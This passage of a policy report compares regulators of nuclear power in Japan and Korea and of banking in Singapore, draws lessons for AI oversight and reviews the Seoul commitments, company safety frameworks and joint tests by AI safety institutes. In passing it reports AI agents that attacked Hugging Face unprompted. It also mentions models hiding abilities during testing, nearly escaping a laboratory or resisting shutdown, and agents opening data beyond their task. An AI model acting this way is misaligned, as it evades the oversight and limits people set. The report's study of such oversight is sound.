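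The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave it no specific instructions. NISA let TEPCO postpone the final report of an earthquake safety check from 2009 to 2016. In the early 1990s, regulators had told power companies that they need not prepare for a long loss of all power, then asked the companies to write the justification for this.

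That request came from the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the industry ministry. So the old system already had a separate safety body, but its staff was small and relied on the companies for much of its knowledge. NISA had the close contact with industry that defenders of a combined AI ministry value, but the Diet's commission still found that NISA lacked expertise.

NISA did sometimes act. In 2002 it revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, and by April 2003 all 17 of the company's reactors were shut for checks. But an engineer had warned the government two years before that disclosure, and officials had given TEPCO the engineer's name.

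### A separate regulator

The Diet passed the act creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in June 2012, shortly before the commission reported. One of its stated purposes, in the NRA's translation (2012), is to solve the problems that can arise when a single government organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear energy. The cabinet had proposed a new agency in January but withdrew its bill after debate. According to the NRA, members of the Diet then introduced their own bill for a highly independent body.

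The prime minister appoints the NRA's five members for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Unless a member is disqualified, for example by bankruptcy or a prison sentence, the prime minister can dismiss them only for incapacity or misconduct, again with both houses' consent. No one who works for a nuclear operator can be a member. A supplementary rule stops the NRA's staff from transferring to offices that promote nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions in the first five years.

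The NRA's first members took office in September 2012 without the Diet's approval (Yurman 2012, *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*). The chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, nevertheless said that no reactor would restart until the NRA had written and applied its own safety rules.

Tanaka could say this because a reactor stayed shut until the NRA approved its restart. Fines mattered much less. Under the act that created the NRA, a company that lies to an accident investigation pays at most 300,000 yen (about $2,000), less than a tenth of the maximum fine in Korea's AI Basic Act. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, can release a model unless a government steps in.

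### What the new regulator refused

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and none ran between September 2013 and August 2015. By the spring of 2026, power companies had restarted 15 of the remaining 33, according to the industry association JAIF. A restart can take years even after approval. JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026) shows that the NRA approved Tokai-2 in 2018, but its owner was still working on safety measures in August 2026.

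The NRA refused an application for the first time on 13 November 2024, for the Tsuruga-2 reactor. Its rules forbid reactor buildings above an active fault, and its experts had concluded in 2013 and 2015 that one ran beneath Tsuruga-2. World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024) reports that the owner disputed this. The refusal came nine years after the owner applied, at a time when the government wanted more reactors running, as ABC News noted.

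The NRA has also been strict with TEPCO, the company that the state has most reason to protect. A government-backed fund has held a majority of TEPCO's voting shares since 2012, so the state shares in its losses. TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor passed the NRA's safety screening in 2017, but the regulator then barred the company from operating it because of flaws in its protection against terrorism, according to Adnkronos' *(Update) Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs*. The reactor did not restart until January 2026. This is encouraging for Korea, where MSIT plans to buy shares in AI developers, because it shows that a state can restrain a company it partly owns if the officials who decide on safety are not responsible for the investment.

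Koppenborg, in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, argues that the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) resisted capture and made companies spend more on safety. *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority* attributes the NRA's independence partly to the expertise it built in-house and partly to its distance from the rest of the bureaucracy. That distance matters in Japan, where ministries are powerful and a regulator may need protection from other officials as much as from companies.

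Reactors stayed shut partly because of the NRA, but also because courts stopped some of them and companies sought the consent of local governments before restarting. Some experts think the NRA has gone too far. The International House of Japan's ten-year review of the accident (2026) quotes George Apostolakis, a former American nuclear regulator, as saying that the NRA is "really killing the industry", and argues that the NRA should also consider how companies can stay in business. Japan burned more coal and gas while its reactors were shut, and a regulator responsible only for reactor safety has little reason to count the harm that pollution from those fuels does to people.

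### Hidden data and softer deadlines

In 2026 Japan learned that the NRA had been deceived despite its independence. Chubu Electric wanted to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, in an area where experts expect a huge earthquake, so it had to show the NRA how strongly the ground might shake.

Chubu said it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and picked the one closest to the average. In fact, employees had chosen the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Employees had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for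 Hamaoka units* (2026).

Chubu gave the NRA earthquake data in 2019 but admitted a possible problem only in January 2026. By December the NRA's secretariat had rated the misconduct at the worst of four levels, Xinhua reported, citing Japanese media. Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its application. Because the reactors had to stay shut during the review, the false data never put a running reactor at risk.

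An AI developer could deceive a safety institute in much the same way. It could run a test on a model hundreds of times, choose a reassuring result and report only the runs that make that result look typical. If the model were already on sale, the public would bear the risk until someone noticed. An institute could make this harder by running the tests itself or demanding the records of every run.

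The NRA may also be becoming less strict. In 2020 it held Kyushu Electric to a deadline for anti-terrorism facilities, and two reactors at Sendai had to stop. *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NRA extended such deadlines, which prevented a shutdown. In 2023 its members had voted four to one for new rules that fitted the government's plan to let reactors run beyond 60 years. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change. None of this amounts to a return to NISA, and longer deadlines may be sensible. But although the law protects the NRA's members from dismissal, a government can still set a new energy policy and expect the regulator to fit in with it.

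### Korea's forged certificates

Korea set up its Nuclear Safety and Security Commission in October 2011. Until then, the science ministry had both overseen nuclear safety and promoted nuclear research. The new commission had to oversee a single state-owned company, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), which ran all of the country's nuclear power plants.

The commission faced its first test within months, when the Kori-1 reactor lost all power for 12 minutes during maintenance in February 2012. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International (2017), a manager hid the power loss from the commission and deleted records, although the law required the plant to report it.

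In November 2012 the energy ministry announced that suppliers had forged safety documents for reactor parts. World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors* reports about 60 forged certificates from eight suppliers, covering 7,682 parts delivered between 2003 and 2012. The parts were not critical for safety, but KHNP had to shut down the two reactors that contained most of them while it replaced the parts.

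In May 2013, an anonymous whistleblower led inspectors to control cables that had failed their safety tests but received certificates anyway. These cables carry signals to a reactor's control systems in an accident. Physics Today's *South Korea shuts down reactors for falsified safety certifications* (2013) reports that Korea's nuclear safety commission shut two reactors and delayed the start of two more. Only 13 of the country's 23 reactors were then running, and the commission expected electricity shortages that summer.

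Investigators later found that just under 1% of the documents for eight more reactors, some still under construction, were false (2,010 of 218,000), according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. Prosecutors indicted 100 people, Power Magazine reports.

Most of the forgery happened before the commission existed, so it is weak evidence against separation, but it does show that a separate regulator can still depend on the industry's own checks. The commission was willing to shut reactors just before summer, when doing so was most expensive for the country and for a state company, but it had not found the cables itself. Most of the people in the seemingly thorough chain of checks worked for the industry. A private laboratory had tested the cables, and an engineering company in the same state power group as KHNP was supposed to check the results.

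A separate AI regulator would face the same difficulty if it relied on testers hired by developers. Protecting whistleblowers would help, since an anonymous tip exposed the problem when the certificates had failed to.

### Singapore's central bank

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the strongest evidence that a regulator can promote its industry and still be strict. By law it must supervise financial institutions and make Singapore an internationally competitive financial centre. A senior minister usually chairs it, so it is formally less independent than Japan's NRA.

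MAS's best-known cases concern 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund from which, according to American prosecutors, a group of insiders stole about $4.5 billion. Some of the money passed through banks in Singapore. In May 2016 MAS closed the local business of the Swiss bank BSI for 41 breaches of its money-laundering rules and fined it S$13.3 million. This was the first time MAS had withdrawn a merchant bank's approval since 1984, according to Out-Law's *Singapore regulator shuts bank for the first time since 1984*. In October it closed the local business of a second Swiss bank, Falcon, citing a "persistent and severe lack of understanding" of those rules (Fortune, 2016).

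*Singapore fines Credit Suisse, UOB* (Park and Chanjaroen, 2017) reports that by the end of its two-year review, MAS had fined eight banks a total of S$29.1 million and banned some former bankers from the industry for life. BSI and Falcon paid S$17.6 million of this and the other six banks paid S$11.5 million, according to The Malaysian Insight.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Both of the banks that MAS closed were foreign, and Singapore lost little by their closure. MAS fined the local banks DBS and UOB S$1 million and S$900,000. DBS, in which the state investor Temasek holds a large stake, earned more than S$4 billion in 2016, so its fine equalled about two hours' profit. DBS's failings may not have warranted a harsher penalty, but the cases do not show whether MAS would close a national champion.

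MAS also acted late. Private Banker International reports that MAS inspected Falcon in 2013, found weaknesses and fined it only S$300,000. A second inspection in 2015 found more breaches. By then, journalists had exposed the scandal, and MAS had help from foreign regulators, including Switzerland's.

Its later record with local banks is better. In 2023 police arrested ten foreigners in a case involving more than S$3 billion. Two years later MAS fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million over the case, but closed none of them. *MAS slaps 9 financial institutions with $27.45m in penalties* (Sun and Tan, 2025) reports that UOB paid more than S$5 million, close to the highest penalty.

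MAS went further with DBS in November 2023, after the bank's digital services had repeatedly failed. For six months it barred DBS from buying new businesses and from making inessential changes to its computer systems, so that the bank would focus on making its services reliable. MAS did this even though it also promoted the industry and DBS was Singapore's largest bank. But the problem was impossible to ignore because customers had been locked out of their accounts, and DBS could keep serving them during the pause.

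Singapore's circumstances probably explain much of this strictness. Its financial industry depends on foreigners trusting that their money is safe there, so a scandal hurts business. Ravi Menon, who then ran MAS, admitted in 2016 that 1MDB had dented Singapore's reputation as a clean financial centre. A bank in Singapore also needs foreign banks to handle its dollar payments, and they can refuse if they think it launders money. Because the country had more than a hundred foreign banks, MAS could close two without losing the industry.

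Singapore's well-paid, highly selective civil service may also help, since MAS can attract people who understand banking and need no favours from banks. But good officials cannot be the whole explanation, because METI's nuclear agency was captured by the industry it regulated even though METI was among the most prestigious employers in Japan.

### Whether AI is more like reactors or banks

A regulator that also promotes its industry seems most likely to be strict when strictness protects what it promotes, when it can do without the firm it punishes, and when outsiders would expose it for ignoring violations. Separate regulators can be strict without the first two conditions, as Japan and Korea showed by keeping reactors shut at great cost, but they too need good information and the power to say no. These conditions are an inference from three countries. The studies of the NRA are about reactors,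 so applying the lessons to AI requires a further inference.

| | Nuclear power in Japan and Korea | Banking in Singapore | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible failures | Accidents, but not false data | Few without leaks or foreign investigators | Attacks on outsiders, but few laboratory failures |
| Agreed standards | Detailed, with disputes over sites | Detailed international rules | Few for dangerous abilities |
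| Number of firms | One operator in Korea, ten in Japan | More than 100 foreign banks | Three teams left in Korea's competition |
| Foreign pressure for safety | Mostly advice and peer review | Strong, from regulators and other banks | Growing, from laws in Europe and California |
| Permission needed first | Yes | Yes | Generally no |

AI failures that reach the public are somewhat easier to see than money laundering. Hugging Face, for example, knew that someone had attacked it. But a model that hides an ability during testing, or nearly escapes from a laboratory, is more like the falsified data at Hamaoka, because outsiders learn of it only if the developer or an employee tells them.

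AI falls furthest short of both industries in its standards. A bank inspector can check whether a bank verified a customer's identity. A nuclear inspector can compare a cable with its specification, though the NRA took more than a decade to settle whether there was an active fault under Tsuruga. No one has an equally settled test for whether a model could help start an epidemic or evade control. A ministry that also promotes AI can therefore accept the most reassuring of several plausible tests.

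Korea's AI industry, like its nuclear industry, has few firms, and the two would be more alike if MSIT merged the remaining teams into one national company. Singapore's AI market is more like its banking market, because most of the frontier developers it deals with are foreign. But Singapore could close Falcon because hundreds of other banks offered much the same service. Doing without one of the few companies with the best models would be far harder, and a company that Singapore shut out could still reach users there over the internet.

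Foreign customers do not always push for safety either. Korea sold reactors to the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and agreed to pay a penalty if the Korean reactor they were modelled on was not running by September 2015. In 2013 inspectors found substandard cables in that reactor too, and KHNP replaced them and missed the deadline. The buyer wanted a safe reactor, but its contract made safety work more expensive. A bank in Tokyo that orders a Korean AI model for a fixed date could create the same pressure.

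The foreign pressure that made Singapore supervise its banks strictly came mostly from other governments and from foreign banks that feared those governments. Customers' demand for trust was only part of what made this supervision work, because customers seldom lose anything when their bank launders a stranger's money. Singapore relies on the same demand for trust to make AI safe. The rest of the pressure on AI developers would have to come from foreign governments that could shut an unsafe developer out of a market it needs.

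A government that wants to keep AI promotion and safety regulation in one ministry could still copy the permission rule and require developers above some threshold to get approval before release. A ministry that wanted to help a national champion would then have to formally approve the release, whereas without the rule it could help by doing nothing. NISA shows that a captured regulator will still grant approval, so the ministry would also need to publish the test results behind each decision to approve.

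Japan separated its nuclear regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power only after the Fukushima disaster. Korea created its nuclear safety commission seven months after Fukushima, without waiting for an accident of its own. MSIT could likewise act on the attack on Hugging Face, although it happened abroad and did far less damage than Fukushima.

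## What the four governments have added to international AI safety work

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, so no Korean or Japanese law could have stopped them. Since 2023, Japan, Korea and Singapore have tried to influence foreign developers in other ways, by drafting codes of conduct, hosting summits and running joint tests. Taiwan has had to work mostly outside these arrangements.

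The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the reporting under Japan's code of conduct. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes the reports that companies file as a "quiet but significant revolution". The research group SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies companies published after Korea's summit give outsiders little basis for judging whether a company is doing enough.

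### Japan's code of conduct

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists four results: an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and joint projects. Under the code's 11 points, developers should, for example, look for risks before they release a model, tell the public about its limits and protect it from theft. The G7 set no penalties for breaking the code. In May 2024 Japan formed a group of governments that support the process. The group began with 49 countries and regions, including Korea and Singapore.

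The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, and the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer questions about areas such as risk identification, information security and safety research, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not verify them.

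The first round produced 25 reports, and organisations had filed another 35 by the end of November 2026. Sixteen of the original 25 organisations reported again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Japanese organisations filed 17 of the 60 reports, and organisations from China, Singapore and Taiwan filed none. Korea had three reports, one from the company By My Side Labs and two from Fayston Preparatory School. Naver, Samsung, the three teams left in Korea's model competition, Meta and xAI have not reported.

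The OECD released a simpler version of the questionnaire in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks were among them, but none of these four companies had filed a new report by the end of November.

The early reports contain some useful information. Developers of highly capable models described the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and larger firms had more advanced ways of testing for risks. Several participants said that filling in the questionnaire helped them work out who was responsible for what. But the reports are hard to compare, because the first questionnaire went to both frontier laboratories and small application makers. The new version has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI.

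Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. If nobody checks the answers, a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. The OECD's account of the first round gives no example of a company that delayed or changed a model because of the code.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Korea and Britain hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Naver and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

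Each company promised to define the level of severe risk it would find intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below that level. The thresholds had to be specific enough for someone to assess whether a model had crossed them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model it could not keep below its threshold, and to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

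Freshfields, a law firm, notes that 27 states made a similar promise in Seoul, to identify thresholds for severe risks. The Paris summit ended without an agreed list of thresholds, which left companies to choose their own.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not, among them Mistral AI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit could have prompted at most nine of the 12.

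SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

The frameworks were weak on the central promise made in Seoul, which was to define how much risk each company would accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on this. Many wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which does not commit them to anything. Several also measured their risks against those of competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules.

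SaferAI judged only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and a company could get credit for promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on its tests, although its framework promised to share such results.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog, also rated the signatories and found that they had fallen short of their commitments. Its director still called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward", according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Private groups took on the job of checking compliance because the commitments don't assign it to anyone, and they include no consequence for breaking them.

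### Naver and Samsung

Naver met the deadline months early. Naver (2024) described its first framework that August, which covered both loss of control and misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons. The company aimed to test its most capable systems for signs of loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. It would withhold a general-purpose system until it had added the necessary safeguards, and would not release a high-risk special-purpose system.

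SaferAI gave Naver's framework 10 percent, the second-lowest score of the 12. The framework set a timetable for testing but did not specify which results would count as dangerous, so an outsider could have found out whether Naver had run a test in a given quarter, but not whether the model had failed it.

On 7 July 2026 Naver replaced the framework with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which covers risks to life, economic value and fair treatment in services such as its shopping agent. The new version no longer includes the scale for loss of control or the quarterly tests. The old framework had a category of systems that Naver would not release, whereas Naver now promises to assess the riskiest services before launch and evaluate them further afterwards.

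The new framework is better in some ways. Naver set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026, and a committee of its board makes the final decisions. Naver also says that one service may now combine several models, including other companies', so testing each model separately can miss faults. Lee (2026) reports the same reasons in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*. These reasons explain why Naver added checks on services, but not why it dropped the tests for loss of control.

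The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. They also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Naver could argue that it has no such models. But Naver would then have no published plan for recognising when one of its models becomes dangerous enough for the commitments to apply.

Samsung has done less. Its five-page *AI Safety Framework* describes simulated attacks and tests for problems such as toxic language, bias and false statements. These are sensible checks for consumer products, but the framework sets no threshold for severe risk and includes no promise to stop, though Samsung committed to both in Seoul.

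Samsung's *AI Ethics* presents the framework as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge. It does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate document from the same week. The Korea Times (2024) reported that 14 companies made the voluntary pledge, agreeing to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone could benefit from AI.

LG AI Research and SK Telecom also made the business pledge, but neither they nor Upstage are among the 20 signatories of the frontier commitments. So none of the three teams to which the Korean government is giving chips has made the promise that Korea asked foreign developers to make. MSIT could make signing a condition of the teams' next chip allocation. Signing would require little of them while their models are well behind the leaders', and it would show foreign companies that Korea takes its own summit seriously.

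### The Singapore Consensus

China's government and AI researchers have played a smaller part in these efforts than their importance would suggest. China does not belong to the G7, and Chinese companies mostly ignored their Seoul promises. Singapore, which has good relations with both China and the United States, has been more successful at bringing them together.

In April 2025 Singapore invited more than 100 researchers from 11 countries to a meeting on AI safety, timed to coincide with a large machine-learning conference in the city. Participants came from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. The resulting Singapore Consensus sorts research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling them once they are in use.

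The researchers also looked for work that rivals could share without losing an advantage. Competing aircraft makers, for example, all benefit when they exchange information about accidents. A better test for whether an AI system is deceiving its users could help both an American and a Chinese laboratory without making either's model more capable. Rivals would find it harder to share research that improves both safety and performance, such as ways to make a model follow instructions more reliably.

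A list of priorities does not fund research or require anyone to do it, and it is hard to show that the list led to any particular project. The meeting did lead to further work. Singapore held another exchange in May 2026 and has published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Regular meetings may matter more than any one document, because researchers who already know each other can talk more easily when relations between their governments are bad.

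### Southeast Asia

Singapore has also worked through ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. In February 2024, ASEAN's digital ministers met in Singapore and adopted a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics. A year later they added a guide to generative AI. Both closely resemble Singapore's own frameworks. A bank in Jakarta or a hospital in Manila can use them as a starting point, but they set few expectations for frontier developers.

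Singapore's tests of AI systems in regional languages have produced more new information. In the first Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, people from nine countries tried to make AI systems produce biased answers in ten Asia-Pacific languages. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that safeguards were weaker and more attacks succeeded in the regional languages than in English. It calls Singapore a "bright spot" for this work, making it one of the sources that most clearly support the view that smaller countries contribute something the leading countries neglect.

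Singapore has since repeated the exercise. J-AISI brought private Japanese security companies to the January 2026 round so they could learn how to run such attacks. Participants again found weak protection in languages other than English, this time in finished AI applications.

### A network of institutes

Korea's summit also led to the main forum for cooperation among AI safety institutes. In the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), Japan, Korea, Singapore, seven other countries and the European Union affirmed that working together on the science of AI safety was important. Six months later, institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to launch a network that described itself as a forum for technical experts (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). China is not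 among its ten members, which are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United States.

The network's members planned to share research, test models together, agree on how to interpret the results and include countries at all levels of development. They did not give the network any power over developers or promise to act on bad test results.

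As the politics of AI changed, Britain and the United States both took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names in 2025. Kim Myung-joo of Korea's institute told MLex that some members of the network blocked a proposal to rename it too when they met in Canada that July (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). By December the members had agreed to call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

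The work changed as well as the name. In October 2025 Kim said that institutes were moving from theoretical threats towards security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). There was good reason for this shift, because criminals were already using AI. But nine months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and tests that look only for malicious users would miss that kind of danger.

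The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for independent testers and covers, for example, how to choose a benchmark, how to get a model to show its full ability and which records to keep. These details matter because two testers can get very different results from the same model if one gives it more time or better tools.

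Singapore's institute wrote a companion paper on testing whole AI systems instead of models alone. A bank's chatbot may have filters that make it safer than the model inside it, or access to customers' accounts that makes it more dangerous. Singapore recommends that testers build realistic environments and examine both the result and how the system reached it.

Korea's institute has also made agreements outside the network's meetings, including one signed with its Canadian counterpart in July 2026 to cooperate on AI safety (Khan, 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*).

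### The joint tests

The members have run three joint tests, and Korea and Singapore have run another by themselves.

| Test | Who led it | What it covered | What it tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Knowledge, invented facts and languages | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| Second, 2025 | Singapore | Safeguards in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B |
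| Third, 2025 | Singapore and Britain | Data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | AI agents |
| Korea and Singapore, 2026 | Both institutes | Data leaks in 12 routine tasks | Three AI agents |

The second test, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages. Another AI model judged the answers, and people at each institute checked them in their own languages.

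The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the type of harm, so testers cannot simply translate an English test and have an AI mark the answers. These differences also matter outside the countries concerned, because an attacker who speaks only English could translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards, then translate the answer back.

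The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download, so they did not need special access from the developers. But both models dated from 2024, and their developers had released successors by the time the full paper appeared in January 2026. The institutes gained a good method from the test but learned little about the models that people were most worried about.

Some members of the network had much more say than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in the test "extractive collaboration". Kenya checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records don't show that it had a right to repeat the test. Singapore built the tools and led the analysis. Somebody had to coordinate the nine institutes, and the network gave Kenya experience it might not have had otherwise.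 But if the aim is for more countries to judge AI for themselves, the next step is to let them run the tests as well.

In the third test, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Singapore's part covered nine languages, with two models acting as agents and two others as judges. The members cared more about learning how to test agents than about the scores. They found that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them.

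Korea and Singapore then tested agents on ordinary office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines five ways an agent can fail, including not recognising that a password is sensitive and sharing internal information with outsiders. Each country's institute ran the same tasks in an environment it had built itself, with its own tools and scoring. If an agent fails in both environments, the cause is more likely to be the agent than the test.

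None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task but opened information they did not need. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* points out that a company measuring only task completion would have missed this. This finding is probably the most useful so far from tests led by any of the four governments, because many companies are now giving agents access to their files.

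The United States belongs to the network but is not listed as a participant in the second or third tests. That supports the idea that middle powers do work the great powers neglect. It also means that the government with the most influence over frontier developers did not help produce the findings and has less reason to act on them. The tests that Singapore led dealt mostly with everyday harms. None examined whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would resist being shut down.

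### Taiwan's exclusion

Taiwan has an evaluation centre and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is not a member of the network. This is mainly because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China objects when international bodies admit it. Taiwan is also outside the United Nations and the OECD, and it did not sign the Seoul statement.

Taiwan's exclusion weakens the network's testing in Mandarin, because the network has no institute from the democracy where most people speak the language. When Academia Sinica's language model gave Beijing's answers to questions about Taiwan in 2023, local users noticed within days, but foreign testers checking the same answers in Mandarin might have found nothing wrong.

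Taiwan has other routes, including APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, which it joined as "Chinese Taipei". At the meeting that Korea hosted in Gyeongju in 2025, APEC's leaders adopted an AI initiative that the United States and China supported. The initiative is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, but Taiwan took part on the same terms as the other members. However, the host has a large influence on the agenda and changes every year, and China's turn came in 2026.

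Taiwan and partners including the United States and Japan also run the Global Cooperation and Training Framework, which holds workshops for foreign officials on subjects such as cybersecurity. In 2023 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, to ask citizens how AI should behave.

Taiwan could do some of the network's work without joining it. Singapore and Japan have both released their testing software to the public, and Taiwan's centre could run the same tests and publish its results in the same format. This would not give Taiwan the information that institutes share privately, such as an early warning about a fault in an unreleased model.

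### New Delhi and the United Nations

The AI summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 gave the three network members another chance to promote their existing work. Japan's communications ministry held a session there with the OECD on the Hiroshima reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). A month earlier, Japan had held a forum on trustworthy AI in Hiroshima.

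The network also met in New Delhi and released a document on what its members agreed about testing. One point, J-AISI reports, was that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. This is a modest result for 15 months of cooperation, but it is less obvious than it sounds, because a test that helps a hospital choose between two models may be useless to a government that wants to know whether either model could help a hacker.

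At the United Nations, Korea has concentrated on AI and war. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, proposed by Korea and the Netherlands, that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In September 2025 President Lee Jae-myung chaired a Security Council debate on AI. Korea's work at the UN covers military uses of AI, which most civilian AI rules, including Korea's own AI Basic Act, leave out, but it has not yet produced any limits on weapons.

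Singapore has spoken more for small countries. It published an AI handbook for them with Rwanda in 2024, and Josephine Teo took part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026. Japan, Korea and Singapore all supported the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in 2024. Taiwan could not take part in this work because it has no UN seat.

Japan's Cabinet Office now wants Japan to "take the lead" in developing international governance of AI. Japan has the best record of the four in getting governments to agree on a text, but it would be more persuasive if its own developers had to follow that text.

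### From voluntary promises to law

The strongest evidence that this work has had practical effects comes from laws elsewhere. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to supply a safety framework like those companies promised in Seoul. California requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The frameworks that companies had already written voluntarily gave legislators working examples that they could make compulsory.

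In the Seoul commitments, 20 companies on three continents agreed to adopt these frameworks, which three laboratories were already using. After promising in public to follow a rule, a company has a harder time telling legislators that it is unworkable. Seoul deserves only part of the credit, because American developers had invented the frameworks and might have spread them without a summit.

Legal deadlines also seem to have improved the frameworks more than the promise did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. It still described the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case about the promises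 themselves, although the voluntary commitment did get most companies to write a framework.

The joint tests could become binding in a similar way, through technical standards. J-AISI supplies staff for the Japanese side of the international committee on AI standards, which is working on how to test AI systems and certify that they meet the rules. Standards are voluntary too, until a government or a large customer requires them. If regulators adopted the methods that Singapore and Korea developed for agents, a developer's agents would have to handle data safely in Korean and Malay as well as English.

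Korea does not yet legally require developers to publish safety frameworks, as companies promised to do at its own summit. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act requires developers to send their risk assessments to MSIT. Koreans can read how OpenAI plans to manage severe risks because a California law requires the company to publish its plans, but no Korean law requires LG to do the same.

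## Whether middle powers can restrain frontier developers abroad

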